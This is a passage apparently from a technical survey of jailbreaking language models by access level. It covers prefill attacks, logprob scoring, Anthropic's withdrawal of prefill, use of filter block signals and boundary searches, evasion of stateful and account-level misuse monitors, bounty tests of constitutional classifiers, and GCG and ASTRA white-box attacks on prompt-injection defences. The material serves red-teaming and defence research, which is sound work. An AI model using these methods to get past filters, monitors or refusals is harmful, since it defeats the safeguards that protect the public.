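*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) reports the largest test of other prefills an attacker might write. The researchers, from the non-profit institute FAR.AI, tested 50 models from six developers, including the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. An open model whose refusals had already been removed wrote prefills for each request in 20 styles, and simple programs produced three more styles by scrambling or re-spelling text. With five variants of each style, every request got 115 attempts.

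The main test set was ClearHarm, a dataset of 179 requests that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Two classifier models evaluated each request and reply without the prefill. An attack counted as successful only if both classified the reply as harmful and one of them also scored it at least 0.8 out of 1 for helpfulness.

Repetition alone would be expected to produce some successes in 115 attempts, so Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests, which left little room for prefill to raise the success rate. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more consistently, so the comparison is more informative for them.

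On six large recent models, the best single style succeeded on more than 90% of requests for four models, 74% for GLM-4.7, and a lower share for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. An attacker who tried all 23 styles succeeded on nearly every request for nearly every model, and on 75% for that version of Qwen3-Next. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones in the same family, and in one Qwen3 family they were more vulnerable.

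The success rate depended heavily on the opening. Averaged over the six models, a generic phrase of agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, agreement that named the subject of the request on 47.1%, and the best of the more elaborate styles on 73.7%. Styles that garbled the text did poorly.

Recent models often recover from a prefill of generic agreement, such as a bare "yes". This does not fit the simplest version of the shallow-alignment explanation, in which getting past the first few words is enough. The recovery may partly reflect deeper safety training since Llama 2, but the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Qi and colleagues prefilled the start of a harmful answer, which gives the model content to continue as well as a tone.

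Struppek and colleagues relied on automated judges and did not check whether the harmful replies were factually correct. Their requests were mostly for general information, so the rates may not hold for harder technical questions. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking in compressed form to save memory, and the original models could behave somewhat differently.

Anyone who runs these models locally also has white-box access and could remove the refusals by editing the weights, which is known as abliteration. Abliteration succeeded about as often as prefilling, at 98.3% on GPT-OSS 120B and 78.2% on the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. When GPT-5.2 compared the quality of successful replies in pairs, it chose the prefilled ones 86.9% of the time for GPT-OSS but the abliterated ones 92.2% of the time for Qwen3-Next. Prefilling is easier and has far fewer requirements, so it also works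 on hosted models that accept a prefill.

### Where reasoning models differ

With a reasoning model, an attacker can prefill the chain of thought or the final answer. Struppek and colleagues usually prefilled the start of the chain of thought. Successful attacks on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking typically produced the harmful material in the chain of thought, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. They counted attacks as successful despite such refusals because the chain of thought contained organised instructions or code.

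That choice makes sense for open-weight models, whose users can read everything. On a service that accepted a prefill but hid the model's reasoning, the same attack would often return only the refusal. A success rate measured this way therefore depends on the attacker being able to see the reasoning as well as on prefill access.

GPT-OSS resisted prefills placed in its reasoning. With the 120-billion-parameter model, all 23 prefill styles together succeeded on only 25% of requests. In most failures, the model noted that the request was disallowed and then refused. When the attackers skipped the reasoning and prefilled the final answer instead, the success rate rose to at least 99%. Much of the model's protection evidently came from its reasoning, which an attacker who controls the template can skip.

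Skipping the working also made the model less capable. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-OSS 120B normally scored 96.2%, and most styles lowered that by 10 to 54 percentage points. The loss would be smaller for harmful requests that need only factual recall.

Struppek and colleagues then wrote prefills tailored to the way particular models begin their reasoning. A single tailored prefill succeeded on 92.2% of requests to GPT-OSS, with longer answers and a drop of only 4.8 points in mathematics. On the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, the tailored prefill succeeded on 54.8% of requests, compared with about 32% for the best general style. The rate rose to 83.8% when the researchers also cut the reasoning short. They did little to refine either prefill, so higher rates are probably possible. A low success rate for off-the-shelf prefills is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist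 an attacker who has studied it.

### Later defences

Several newer training methods make prefill attacks succeed less often but don't reliably stop them. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged safety training with standard DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. It measures how strongly each method suppressed the unsafe token at each position in a rejected reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training. The staged models also resisted prefill better, as expected from Qi and colleagues' account, although the comparison doesn't show that the deeper suppression was the cause.

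*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method designed for jailbreaks in the prompt. It calls prefill "a different threat model" and reports those results separately. When the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer were prefilled, the method reduced average attack success across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. It failed on Llama 3 8B, where attack success stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%, so the other four models must have averaged only about 5% or 6%. The paper concludes that some models may still need training on prefills themselves.

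*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) does train on them, using 23 prefills per request based on Struppek and colleagues' list. It measures the result as a difference:

$$\text{PAR} = P(\text{comply} \mid x,\ \hat{y}_{1:k}) - P(\text{comply} \mid x)$$

This "prefill attack rate" leaves out requests that the model would have answered anyway, so it can make a weak model look safer than it is. A model that already complies with 80% of requests can't score above 20 points, however easily a prefill sways it. The baseline compliance rate should therefore be reported too.

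Other defences act while the model is running. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant turn into the middle of a reply. The model's activations at those tokens separate harmful replies from harmless ones much more clearly than those at the tokens it has just generated, and the separation improves as the reply gets longer. *J-Anchor* (2026), which requires no fine-tuning, measures signs of harmfulness and refusal before the model reads the prefill, then uses them to restore refusal while the model processes the prefill and generates the rest of the reply.

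*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a study of models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, recommends running a safety classifier on the prompt. Standard language models process text from left to right, so nothing in the reply can change the values computed for the prompt. A prefill therefore can't affect a classifier that reads only those values, although a disguised prompt still might.

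A company that runs its own model can use any of these. Someone who has downloaded the weights can switch off a check that runs beside the model, so for open-weight models only changes to the weights offer any protection. Even those changes are easy to undo. In Qi and colleagues' tests, six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 87.9% in Llama 2 7B Chat without recovery training. The model with recovery training held up better in several cases but remained vulnerable.

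### Scoring a chosen reply

Prefill becomes more informative when the interface also returns logprobs. The log-probability of a whole reply is the sum of the logprobs of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x,\ y_{<t})$$

An attacker with both prefill and logprob access can calculate the log-probability of any reply they choose by adding up the logprobs of its tokens. They request one token with no prefill and read the logprob of $y_1$, then prefill $y_1$ and read the logprob of $y_2$, and so on. A reply of $n$ tokens takes $n$ queries.

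Suppose a three-token reply has probabilities of 0.001, 0.9 and 0.95 at its three positions. The logprobs are about −6.91, −0.11 and −0.05, which sum to −7.06, a probability of roughly 0.00086. The per-token values are more useful than the total because they show that the first token accounts for nearly all of the low probability, and that prefilling it would raise the chance of getting the rest to about 86%.

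Without prefill, the attacker sees scores only along replies that the model generates. They could read the first token's score of −6.91 if that token was on the returned list, but the model would then usually generate a refusal, and all later scores would be for continuations of that refusal. To read the second token's score, they would have to resample until the model happened to produce the first token, which takes about a thousand attempts on average. Reading the score at a later position would take about a million attempts if the tokens before it had a joint probability of one in a million.

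The top-$k$ limit still applies at each step. If the chosen token is missing from the list, the sum is only an upper limit, unless the attacker can recover the missing score with a token bias. Most interfaces accept text and split it into tokens themselves, so a prefill that ends in the middle of a word may not split the way it would in the full reply.

This score helps a search most when a model has deeper alignment. The probability of the first word is a good guide if the model nearly always continues the reply as it began, but it is misleading if the model often agrees and then refuses. Scoring a longer reply would distinguish these cases.

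The two permissions don't always come together. In 2024, Anthropic's interface accepted prefills for the Claude 3 models but returned no logprobs.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of prefill

Anthropic's documentation once promoted prefill as a "powerful technique" for skipping introductions, enforcing data formats such as JSON, and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that the feature exposed a proprietary model to the same attack as open models. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* says that prefill later did not work with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons before replying.

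Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 without support for prefill on 5 February 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the other Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and later models don't support it either. These models return an error if a request ends with a prefilled assistant message. Earlier models still accept prefill, but Anthropic has scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November 2026, and warned in October that code using prefill with Claude Haiku 4.5 could break on its successor.

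The restriction also applies to customers who use Claude through other companies. *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a June 2026 complaint on Google's developer forum, includes the error message that the conversation must end with a user message. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes a fix for software that sends such requests by accident. The fix adds a user message at the end, so the text that would have been a prefill becomes a completed assistant turn in the conversation history.

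Anthropic's stated reason is that models now follow instructions well enough that "most use cases of prefill no longer require it". It doesn't mention attacks. Safety may have played a part, but a technical reason is also plausible. Newer Claude models usually reason before they answer, and a prefilled answer would leave no place for the reasoning. On Claude Opus 5.5, customers can't turn reasoning off.

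Anthropic still lets customers write assistant messages earlier in the conversation, but recent models check some of this history. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a request can fail if it sends back one of the model's reasoning blocks after changing anything that came before it. For Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, this check applies to every account. The check requires a reasoning block, so it would apparently not catch an invented history without one.

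Anthropic's change protects only its own newer models, and not all other providers have followed. Struppek and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that several provider interfaces supported prefill. Open-weight models also allow it wherever a user controls the template.

Some of the lost uses of prefill are easier for customers to replace than others. For data formats, Anthropic recommends structured outputs, which force a reply to follow a given layout. They are more dependable than prefilling an opening bracket, but they are also a limited form of control over decoding, so they belong in a capability profile. An instruction can usually prevent an unwanted introduction, and software can delete any that remain.

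Resuming an interrupted reply is harder without prefill. Anthropic suggests quoting the end of the reply in a new user message and asking Claude to continue, but the model may repeat or rephrase something, whereas a prefilled reply would continue from the exact word. Customers also used prefill to get past unnecessary refusals. Anthropic says that Claude now refuses more appropriately and that a clear prompt should be enough. Allowing prefill for this purpose would also help attackers, because it gets past justified refusals in the same way as mistaken ones.

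Outside researchers also now need special access from Anthropic to prefill harmful openings of different lengths and test whether a new Claude model recovers, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama 2. Removing prefill still looks reasonable for a company that keeps its weights private, since prefill takes almost no skill to exploit and most customers have a workable substitute.

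## Classifier-feedback access

Logprob and prefill access expose the model itself, but many services also run a safety filter around the model. An attacker has classifier-feedback access if the service reveals anything about the filter's decisions, even just that it blocked a request.

### Refusals, blocks and verdicts

A refusal is text that the model generates, such as an apology. A block comes from the surrounding system, which may keep a request from reaching the model, withhold the reply or cut it off partway. Researchers add a judge's verdict afterwards, and users of the service never see it.

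All three appear in a test by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes the filters Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers took about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model. Language models removed the refusals and graded the remaining replies against a list of criteria for each question. The researchers then ran the filter on the same exchanges and counted an attack as failed if the filter flagged it at any point. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the attacks' success, since a user could have read the harmful part of a reply before the filter stopped it.

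A reply that passes the filter may still be of little use to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that got past an earlier filter by disguising the request and the reply. When they applied the same disguises to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

### Forms of feedback

Services can reveal a filter's decision in several ways, which differ in how much they help an attacker and an honest user.

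| Feedback | What an attacker learns | What an honest user learns |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | Only that the wanted answer did not arrive | Nothing about the cause |
| Blocked or allowed | Which side of the filter's threshold the request fell on | That a filter, not the model, stopped the request |
| Category | Which rule the request triggered | Which topic caused the problem |
| Numerical score | How far the request was from the threshold | Little they can act on |
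| Stopping point | Roughly which part of the reply triggered the filter | Which part of the reply caused the problem |

The stopping point is hard to hide when a service displays replies as the model writes them. Anthropic's newer filters check a reply in batches of tokens, and one flag blocks everything that follows, so a user watching the reply appear could see roughly where it stopped. A service could instead hold back the whole reply until the filter has checked it. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that holding text back delays the first word, while showing it immediately releases an opening that the service can't take back.

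### What one bit reveals

Research on image classifiers shows how much an attacker can learn from a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a classifier accepts image A and rejects image B. The attacker blends the two equally and submits the result. If the classifier accepts the blend, the boundary between acceptance and rejection lies somewhere between the blend and B. If it rejects the blend, the boundary lies between A and the blend. Either way, one query has halved the interval, and after $n$ queries its length is

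$$\text{remaining interval} = \frac{1}{2^n}$$

of the original. Ten queries therefore locate the boundary to one part in 1,024, while testing evenly spaced blends in order could take about a thousand queries. The method assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same image. If the line between A and B crosses the boundary several times, the search finds only one of the crossings.

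*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel et al., 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first decision-based attack (one that sees only the classifier's final label) to work well on complex images. It starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong and gradually makes it more like the original picture, whereas most earlier attacks started from the original and changed it until the classifier made a mistake. The Boundary Attack alternates between random steps along the decision boundary and small steps towards the original, and discards any step after which the classifier no longer gets the picture wrong.

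Chen and Jordan's Boundary Attack++, later renamed HopSkipJump, chooses its direction less randomly. It finds the boundary by binary search, then adds small random changes to the image there. The attacker learns the most from a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely, which is roughly true at the boundary. Far from it, nearly every small change gets the same answer. The attack combines the answers into an estimate of the best direction, takes a step and repeats. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) reports that this needed significantly fewer queries than the original Boundary Attack. Decision-based methods have improved so much that Suya and colleagues found them outperforming attacks that could read the top few confidence scores.

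*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reports an automated attack that uses only the filter's decision to flag or allow each interaction.

### Hiding or delaying the signal

A provider can make its filter harder to study by showing the same notice whether the filter blocks a response or the model refuses. An attacker then can't easily tell which of the two to work on, but will still notice that no answer arrived. Returning a plausible false answer would hide more, but an honest user blocked by mistake might rely on it.

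A provider can also delay its response to a detected attack. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) suggests banning a suspicious account after a random number of further queries, so that the attacker can't tell which query revealed the attack. This suits image classifiers, where a few more labels do little harm. A filter against weapons instructions must block immediately, because a single allowed reply may contain what the attacker wanted, but the provider could still delay the ban.

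### Limiting queries

Query limits work best against attacks that need many queries. In Chen and colleagues' tests on small colour images, the Boundary Attack averaged 14,720 queries for each success. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, that would take 15 days on one account, or one day on 15 accounts. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the provider can stop an attacker from opening many accounts.

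Some attacks on language models need so few queries that no practical query limit would stop them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. With at most twelve calls per question, which an ordinary customer could send in a few minutes, the strongest version raised GPT-5's score on 50 harmful biology questions from 1.3% to 50.6%. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers were probably guesses.

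### Detecting related queries

A stateful defence compares each query with earlier ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) lists the usual parts: the classifier to protect, a store of past queries, a similarity measure and a threshold. If a new query is too similar to a stored one, the service rejects the new query or bans the account.

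Chen and colleagues proposed the first such defence for image classifiers. It converts each picture into a short list of numbers, and similar-looking pictures get similar lists. It measures the average distance from a new picture to the 50 nearest pictures from the same account. Searches such as the Boundary Attack submit many near-copies of one picture, which makes this distance unusually small.

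The unmodified attacks still succeeded every time, but the defence detected them repeatedly. The Boundary Attack triggered 288 detections on average, and a label-only version of the gradient-estimating attack by Ilyas and colleagues triggered 6,377 over 325,200 queries. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries. The defence needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison and cleared its store after each detection, so it caught the attacks almost as soon as it could. If every detection led to a ban, the attacker would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one picture. Attackers who disguised their queries by rotating or brightening the pictures still triggered at least a hundred detections on average.

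Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training pictures, submitted in random order, would trigger a detection. At that rate, a customer who sent 1,000 unrelated pictures would have about a 63% chance of at least one false detection, if each were independent. Real customers may also submit similar pictures for innocent reasons, such as several photographs of the same product. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that comparing individual queries can produce false positives in this way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower false-positive rate.

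Their defence also can't detect a transfer attack, which may send the target only one query.

Attackers who can open accounts cheaply can spread their queries so that no single account looks suspicious. *Blacklight* (2020) counters this by storing fingerprints of past queries from all accounts in one place. It reduces each image to a set of short fingerprints that it can compare quickly, and rejects a query that shares too many with an earlier one. It stopped every standard attack in its tests. The store has to be cleared about once a day to keep up with traffic, but *Blacklight* estimates that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish even the fastest attack.

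Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) overcame this protection in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*. They pointed out that each rejection reveals something about which queries the defence treats as similar. This gives attackers a second source of feedback, in addition to the classifier's output. Their attacks used early rejections to estimate how different queries had to be to avoid rejection, then spaced later ones accordingly. Success rates against four stateful defences, including Blacklight and Chen and colleagues' design, rose from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets.

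More recent detectors look for other patterns. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) also examines how the classifier's results change over a sequence of queries, because an attack that is progressing produces related results even when its pictures look different. Attackers will probably adapt to this too, so tests against existing attacks give little indication of how long such a detector will work.

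### Monitoring people who use language models

Similarity between prompts is a weaker clue for language models because the parts of a decomposed task may have little in common. Brown and colleagues instead gave a language model a selection of each user's past prompts and asked whether they suggested misuse. They selected the 30 most suspicious prompts from the user's history, however old, because a monitor that reads only the latest prompts can miss a few harmful ones among many harmless ones.

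They measured the monitor by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. With Llama 3 70B as the monitor, AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users' histories. A smaller model trained for the task improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Both produced many more false positives when harmful prompts were a small part of a user's history.

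Even with a much better monitor, a service could wrongly suspend many people, because attackers are rare. Suppose the service has a million users, including 100 attackers, and its monitor catches 90% of attackers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 attackers and about 10,000 honest users. Suspending every flagged account would be hard to justify, but a human reviewer could use the flags as a starting point.

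Brown and colleagues assumed that the provider could trace all of a person's queries to one account. Sun and colleagues dropped that assumption. They built 91 programming tasks that models refused when asked directly, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of help. They then tested whether ten monitoring policies could stop attackers while denying no more than 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None did so reliably once attackers could use unconnected accounts and retry after a block, even though one policy had exact information about the help each request provided.

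The provider can't see who combines the answers. If two people ask the same harmless question and one is collecting pieces of a harmful task, nothing in the text distinguishes them. Sun and colleagues calculated the best possible result for a defender with complete knowledge of the requests. When honest users returned through recognisable accounts and attackers had one attempt, the defender could stop every attack by denying about 0.8% of the matching harmless requests. When honest users also arrived through new accounts, the defender had to deny 17.5% of them.

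Even in the favourable case, more retries helped attackers. With a 1% limit on wrongful denials, their success rate rose from 37% with two attempts at each piece to 92% with sixteen. Attackers learn from each block that an approach failed, but the provider can't tell from the block whether the person was an attacker.

These results come from synthetic tasks, and Sun and colleagues do not claim to know how often real attackers use unconnected accounts. The results are still a good reason to doubt that better text analysis will be enough. Sun and colleagues list other remedies, including reliable links between accounts, payment, rate limits and making new identities harder to create. Each would also burden honest users, especially people who can't pay or don't want to identify themselves.

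### Tests of deployed filters

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Testers in a public bounty programme spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a dangerous field. But the prototype they tested would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic later reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for a more practical version. The tests of the prototype don't show how well this later version resists attack.

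Cunningham and colleagues then tested several newer designs. The earlier system used separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply, so attackers could exploit it by making each look harmless on its own. An "exchange classifier" evaluates the reply together with the prompt, but running one on all traffic takes a lot of compute. The final system therefore starts with a linear probe, a very small classifier that uses activations the guarded model has already computed. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines their scores.

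Testers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier system | High-risk attacks found | Test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
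| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small and large exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and clear, but the evidence for better security is weaker because testers found so few attacks. If the final system were no safer than the two-classifier exchange system, testers would still find at most one high-risk attack in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. If it were no safer than the earliest system in the table, the chance would be about 12%. These estimates treat every query as an independent attempt, which overstates how much the test can show. The bounty rules, questions and guarded models also changed between tests.

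The testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that made it answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. Testers found no such method for the two-classifier exchange system either, but according to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it with considerable effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss attacks that a better-equipped group would find.

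Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the earlier system refused only 0.073%. The final system refused slightly more traffic than either of the other exchange-classifier designs. The 0.05% figure comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the filter processed real traffic without affecting what users saw.

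The 0.05% is a share of all traffic, not a false-positive rate, because some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%. On a service handling ten million requests a day, that would still mean up to 5,000 mistaken blocks, probably mostly of people with legitimate questions about chemistry and biology. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, a difference that isn't visible in the overall rate.

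### The cost of an unexplained block

A student who gets a generic error after asking about a toxin can't tell whether to reword the question, try again later or look elsewhere. This counts as one failed request in the refusal rate, however much time the student loses.

Withholding the reason for a block can also make honest users look like attackers. Many people respond to an unexplained failure by sending slightly different versions of the same request, which is the pattern that stateful defences look for. Sun and colleagues include these extra requests in their calculations because mistaken blocks cause them. A service that hides its reasons and suspends accounts for repeated similar queries could suspend someone who was only retrying a request it had blocked by mistake.

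Telling users that a filter blocked their request, and perhaps which broad topic triggered it, seems a reasonable compromise for most services. Attackers would often discover the block anyway, and honest users could stop retrying or ask for a review. Naming the topic gives attackers some extra information, so a provider might withhold it for the most dangerous subjects. A numerical score would help attackers much more than honest users, who don't know the threshold and have no practical use for the number.

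For people who regularly work on sensitive subjects, an appeal to a human reviewer would be more useful than a detailed error message. The reviewer could explain the decision or approve the account for that kind of work, without giving every anonymous user immediate feedback on each attempt. Appeals would be slow, and some researchers would have to prove who they are, but they could continue their work without guessing at the filter's rules.

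## White-box access

An attacker who has a model's weights can run the model privately, without rate limits, logs or a provider that might close the account. The attacker can also inspect and alter the model's computation. White-box access combines several abilities, and most attacks need only some of them.

| Ability | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Running the weights | As many queries as the attacker's hardware allows, with an exact score for any chosen reply |
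| Reading activations | Detecting what the model represents internally, such as signs that it will refuse |
| Computing gradients | Estimating how a small change to any input or activation would affect a score |
| Changing activations | Steering a reply without changing the prompt |
| Retraining | Changing the model's behaviour on every later prompt |

Running the model already produces the activations, so reading them takes little extra compute. Computing gradients requires more memory and a second, backward pass through the network. Retraining usually needs even more memory.

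An attacker who can change activations doesn't have to search for words that work. Activations can change by any amount, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly instead of swapping whole tokens in a prompt. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such attacks find failures that prompts rarely trigger, and that a model that withstands them deserves more confidence. A successful attack is harder to interpret. It shows what someone with the weights could do, but there may be no prompt that produces the altered activations, so a chat user might never get the same reply.

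### Greedy coordinate gradient

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, the best-known white-box attack on language models and a source of the transferable strings mentioned in earlier sections.

The attacker adds a suffix to the request and chooses a target reply $y^*$, usually a short phrase that agrees to help and repeats the subject of the request. Zou and colleagues rejected two simpler targets. A complete harmful answer would be too specific, since the model could comply in many other ways. A single agreeing word would be too loose, because the suffix might make the model agree to something else entirely. The loss is the log-probability of the target phrase with its sign reversed:

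$$L(x) = -\sum_{t} \log P(y^*_t \mid x,\ y^*_{<t})$$

A lower loss means that the model is more likely to begin with the phrase. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every possible token at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, list the 256 tokens that the gradient ranks highest.
3. Choose 512 single-token swaps at random from these lists, and run the model on each one to get its actual loss.
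4. Keep the swap with the lowest loss and start again from the new suffix.

The first step needs some explanation, because a token can't change by a small amount. The software represents each token as a long list of zeros with a single one marking its place in the vocabulary. Only lists of that form correspond to text, but the model's formulas also accept values in between. The attacker can therefore calculate how the loss would respond if another token had a little weight at that position. If $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradient values for the current token $a$ and a possible replacement $b$, the estimated effect of the swap is

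$$L(x_{a \to b}) - L(x) \approx g_b - g_a$$

Since $g_a$ is the same for every replacement at that position, the attacker only has to rank the values of $g_b$.

The estimate can be badly wrong because it extends a slope measured at one point to a different token. Suppose it predicts that one swap will lower the loss by 0.8 and another by 0.5. Running the model might show that the first raises the loss by 0.2 and the second lowers it by 0.3, so GCG would choose the second. GCG takes the best of the 512 candidates even if all of them are worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise between steps.

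With a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 100,000, there are two million possible single-token swaps at each step. The gradient narrows these to 5,120, and the attack tests 512 of them. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, or 256,000 evaluations for one request. At 1,000 queries a day, the same number of evaluations would take more than eight months on a hosted service, even if the service returned the necessary scores.

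GCG also outperformed AutoPrompt, an earlier method that chooses one position at each step and tests replacements only there. When both methods tested the same number of candidates, GCG made Vicuna 7B produce 88% of the target harmful strings exactly and Llama 2 7B produce 57%, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. The models are now old, but the comparison shows how much a small change in the search can matter when access and budget stay the same.

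A universal version searches for one suffix that works on many requests. It sums the losses for several requests, and adds another only after the suffix works on those already included. A suffix optimised on 25 requests to Llama 2 7B also worked on 84% of 100 new ones. The search takes more computation because the attacker must evaluate each candidate suffix separately on every request. With all 25 requests included from the start, 500 steps would take 6.4 million evaluations.

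### Whether the gradient helps

Hayase and colleagues found that a search without gradients could outperform the original GCG. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, tested the gradient's contribution more directly. They ran GCG on 50 prompt-injection examples, then repeated the runs with random swaps instead of swaps chosen using the gradient. They kept everything else the same, including the starting suffix, the 500 steps and the 512 candidates per step.

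Neither version was better on average. One could beat the other by a wide margin on a single example, but these differences shrank when Pandya and colleagues averaged over up to five starting suffixes. Researchers who run each version only once could easily mistake a lucky starting suffix for a better method.

The test covered only one kind of task, with a single word as the target, so gradients may help more on other tasks. But if random swaps often work as well as gradient-guided ones, access to the weights helps mostly because an attacker can run hundreds of thousands of evaluations cheaply and privately.

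### Attacks that use attention

Pandya and colleagues concluded that GCG's loss was a poor guide and designed a new loss based on the model's internal attention. A language model contains many attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then combines information from them in those proportions. The weights add up to one, so a head that gives more weight to one part of the prompt must give less to the rest.

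Their attack, ASTRA, targets two defences against prompt injection, StruQ and SecAlign. Both train a model to treat text between special markers as data and to ignore any instructions in it. The attacker plants an instruction in that text and surrounds it with tokens chosen to draw attention to it. If $J$ is the set of positions that the planted instruction occupies and $A_{h,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$ when the model is about to reply, the loss is

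$$L_{\text{att}} = \sum_h w_h \left(1 - \sum_{j \in J} A_{h,j}\right)$$

A head that puts 30% of its attention on the instruction contributes $0.7\,w_h$ to ASTRA's loss, where $w_h$ reflects how strongly small changes in the head's attention affect the probability of the reply the attacker wants. Pandya and colleagues set $w_h$ to zero for the least sensitive three-quarters of the heads. ASTRA minimises this loss for 350 steps, then switches to GCG's usual loss for the last 150.

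The comparison of ASTRA with GCG used 40 examples and the same starting tokens, number of steps and number of candidates for both attacks. An attack succeeded if the reply began with "Hacked". The table gives success rates against SecAlign, in per cent.

| Tokens the attacker can optimise | Llama 3 8B, GCG | Llama 3 8B, ASTRA | Mistral 7B, GCG | Mistral 7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 75.0 |
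| 25 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 | 77.5 |
| 30 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| 35 | 45.0 | 72.5 | 70.0 | 82.5 |

ASTRA did better in every row, although with 20 tokens on Llama 3 the difference was only three examples. Extra tokens helped GCG a great deal too. The first 20 tokens always came after the planted instruction and the extra ones came before it, so their position may explain part of the improvement.

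Although both attacks had the same budget of evaluations, ASTRA took about twice as long as GCG because it has to store and process the attention weights, whose number grows with the square of the prompt's length. Pandya and colleagues had to drop ten of their original 50 examples because they lacked the hardware. They didn't test whether GCG would catch up if it ran for twice as many steps.

StruQ was weaker, and GCG alone broke it on 28 of 40 examples with Mistral and 23 of 40 with Llama 3. ASTRA then succeeded on 10 of the 12 remaining Mistral examples and 8 of the 17 remaining Llama 3 examples. These were second attempts, so another run of GCG might also have broken some of them.

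In all these tests, the attacker has the weights and knows the whole prompt, including the user's own instruction. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. A stranger who plants text on a web page would not normally know what a visitor will ask an assistant to do with it. The results are good evidence that the two defences don't reliably separate instructions from data, but they don't measure how often such a stranger would succeed.

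### White-box tests and the worst case

Researchers often treat a white-box test as the worst case, on the grounds that a defence which survives it should also survive weaker attackers. For the best possible attacker this is correct, because someone with the weights can run any text-only search on a private copy. Let $r^*(C)$ be the share of requests on which a defence holds against the best possible attacker with permissions $C$. If $C'$ includes everything in $C$, then

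$$r^*(C') \leq r^*(C)$$

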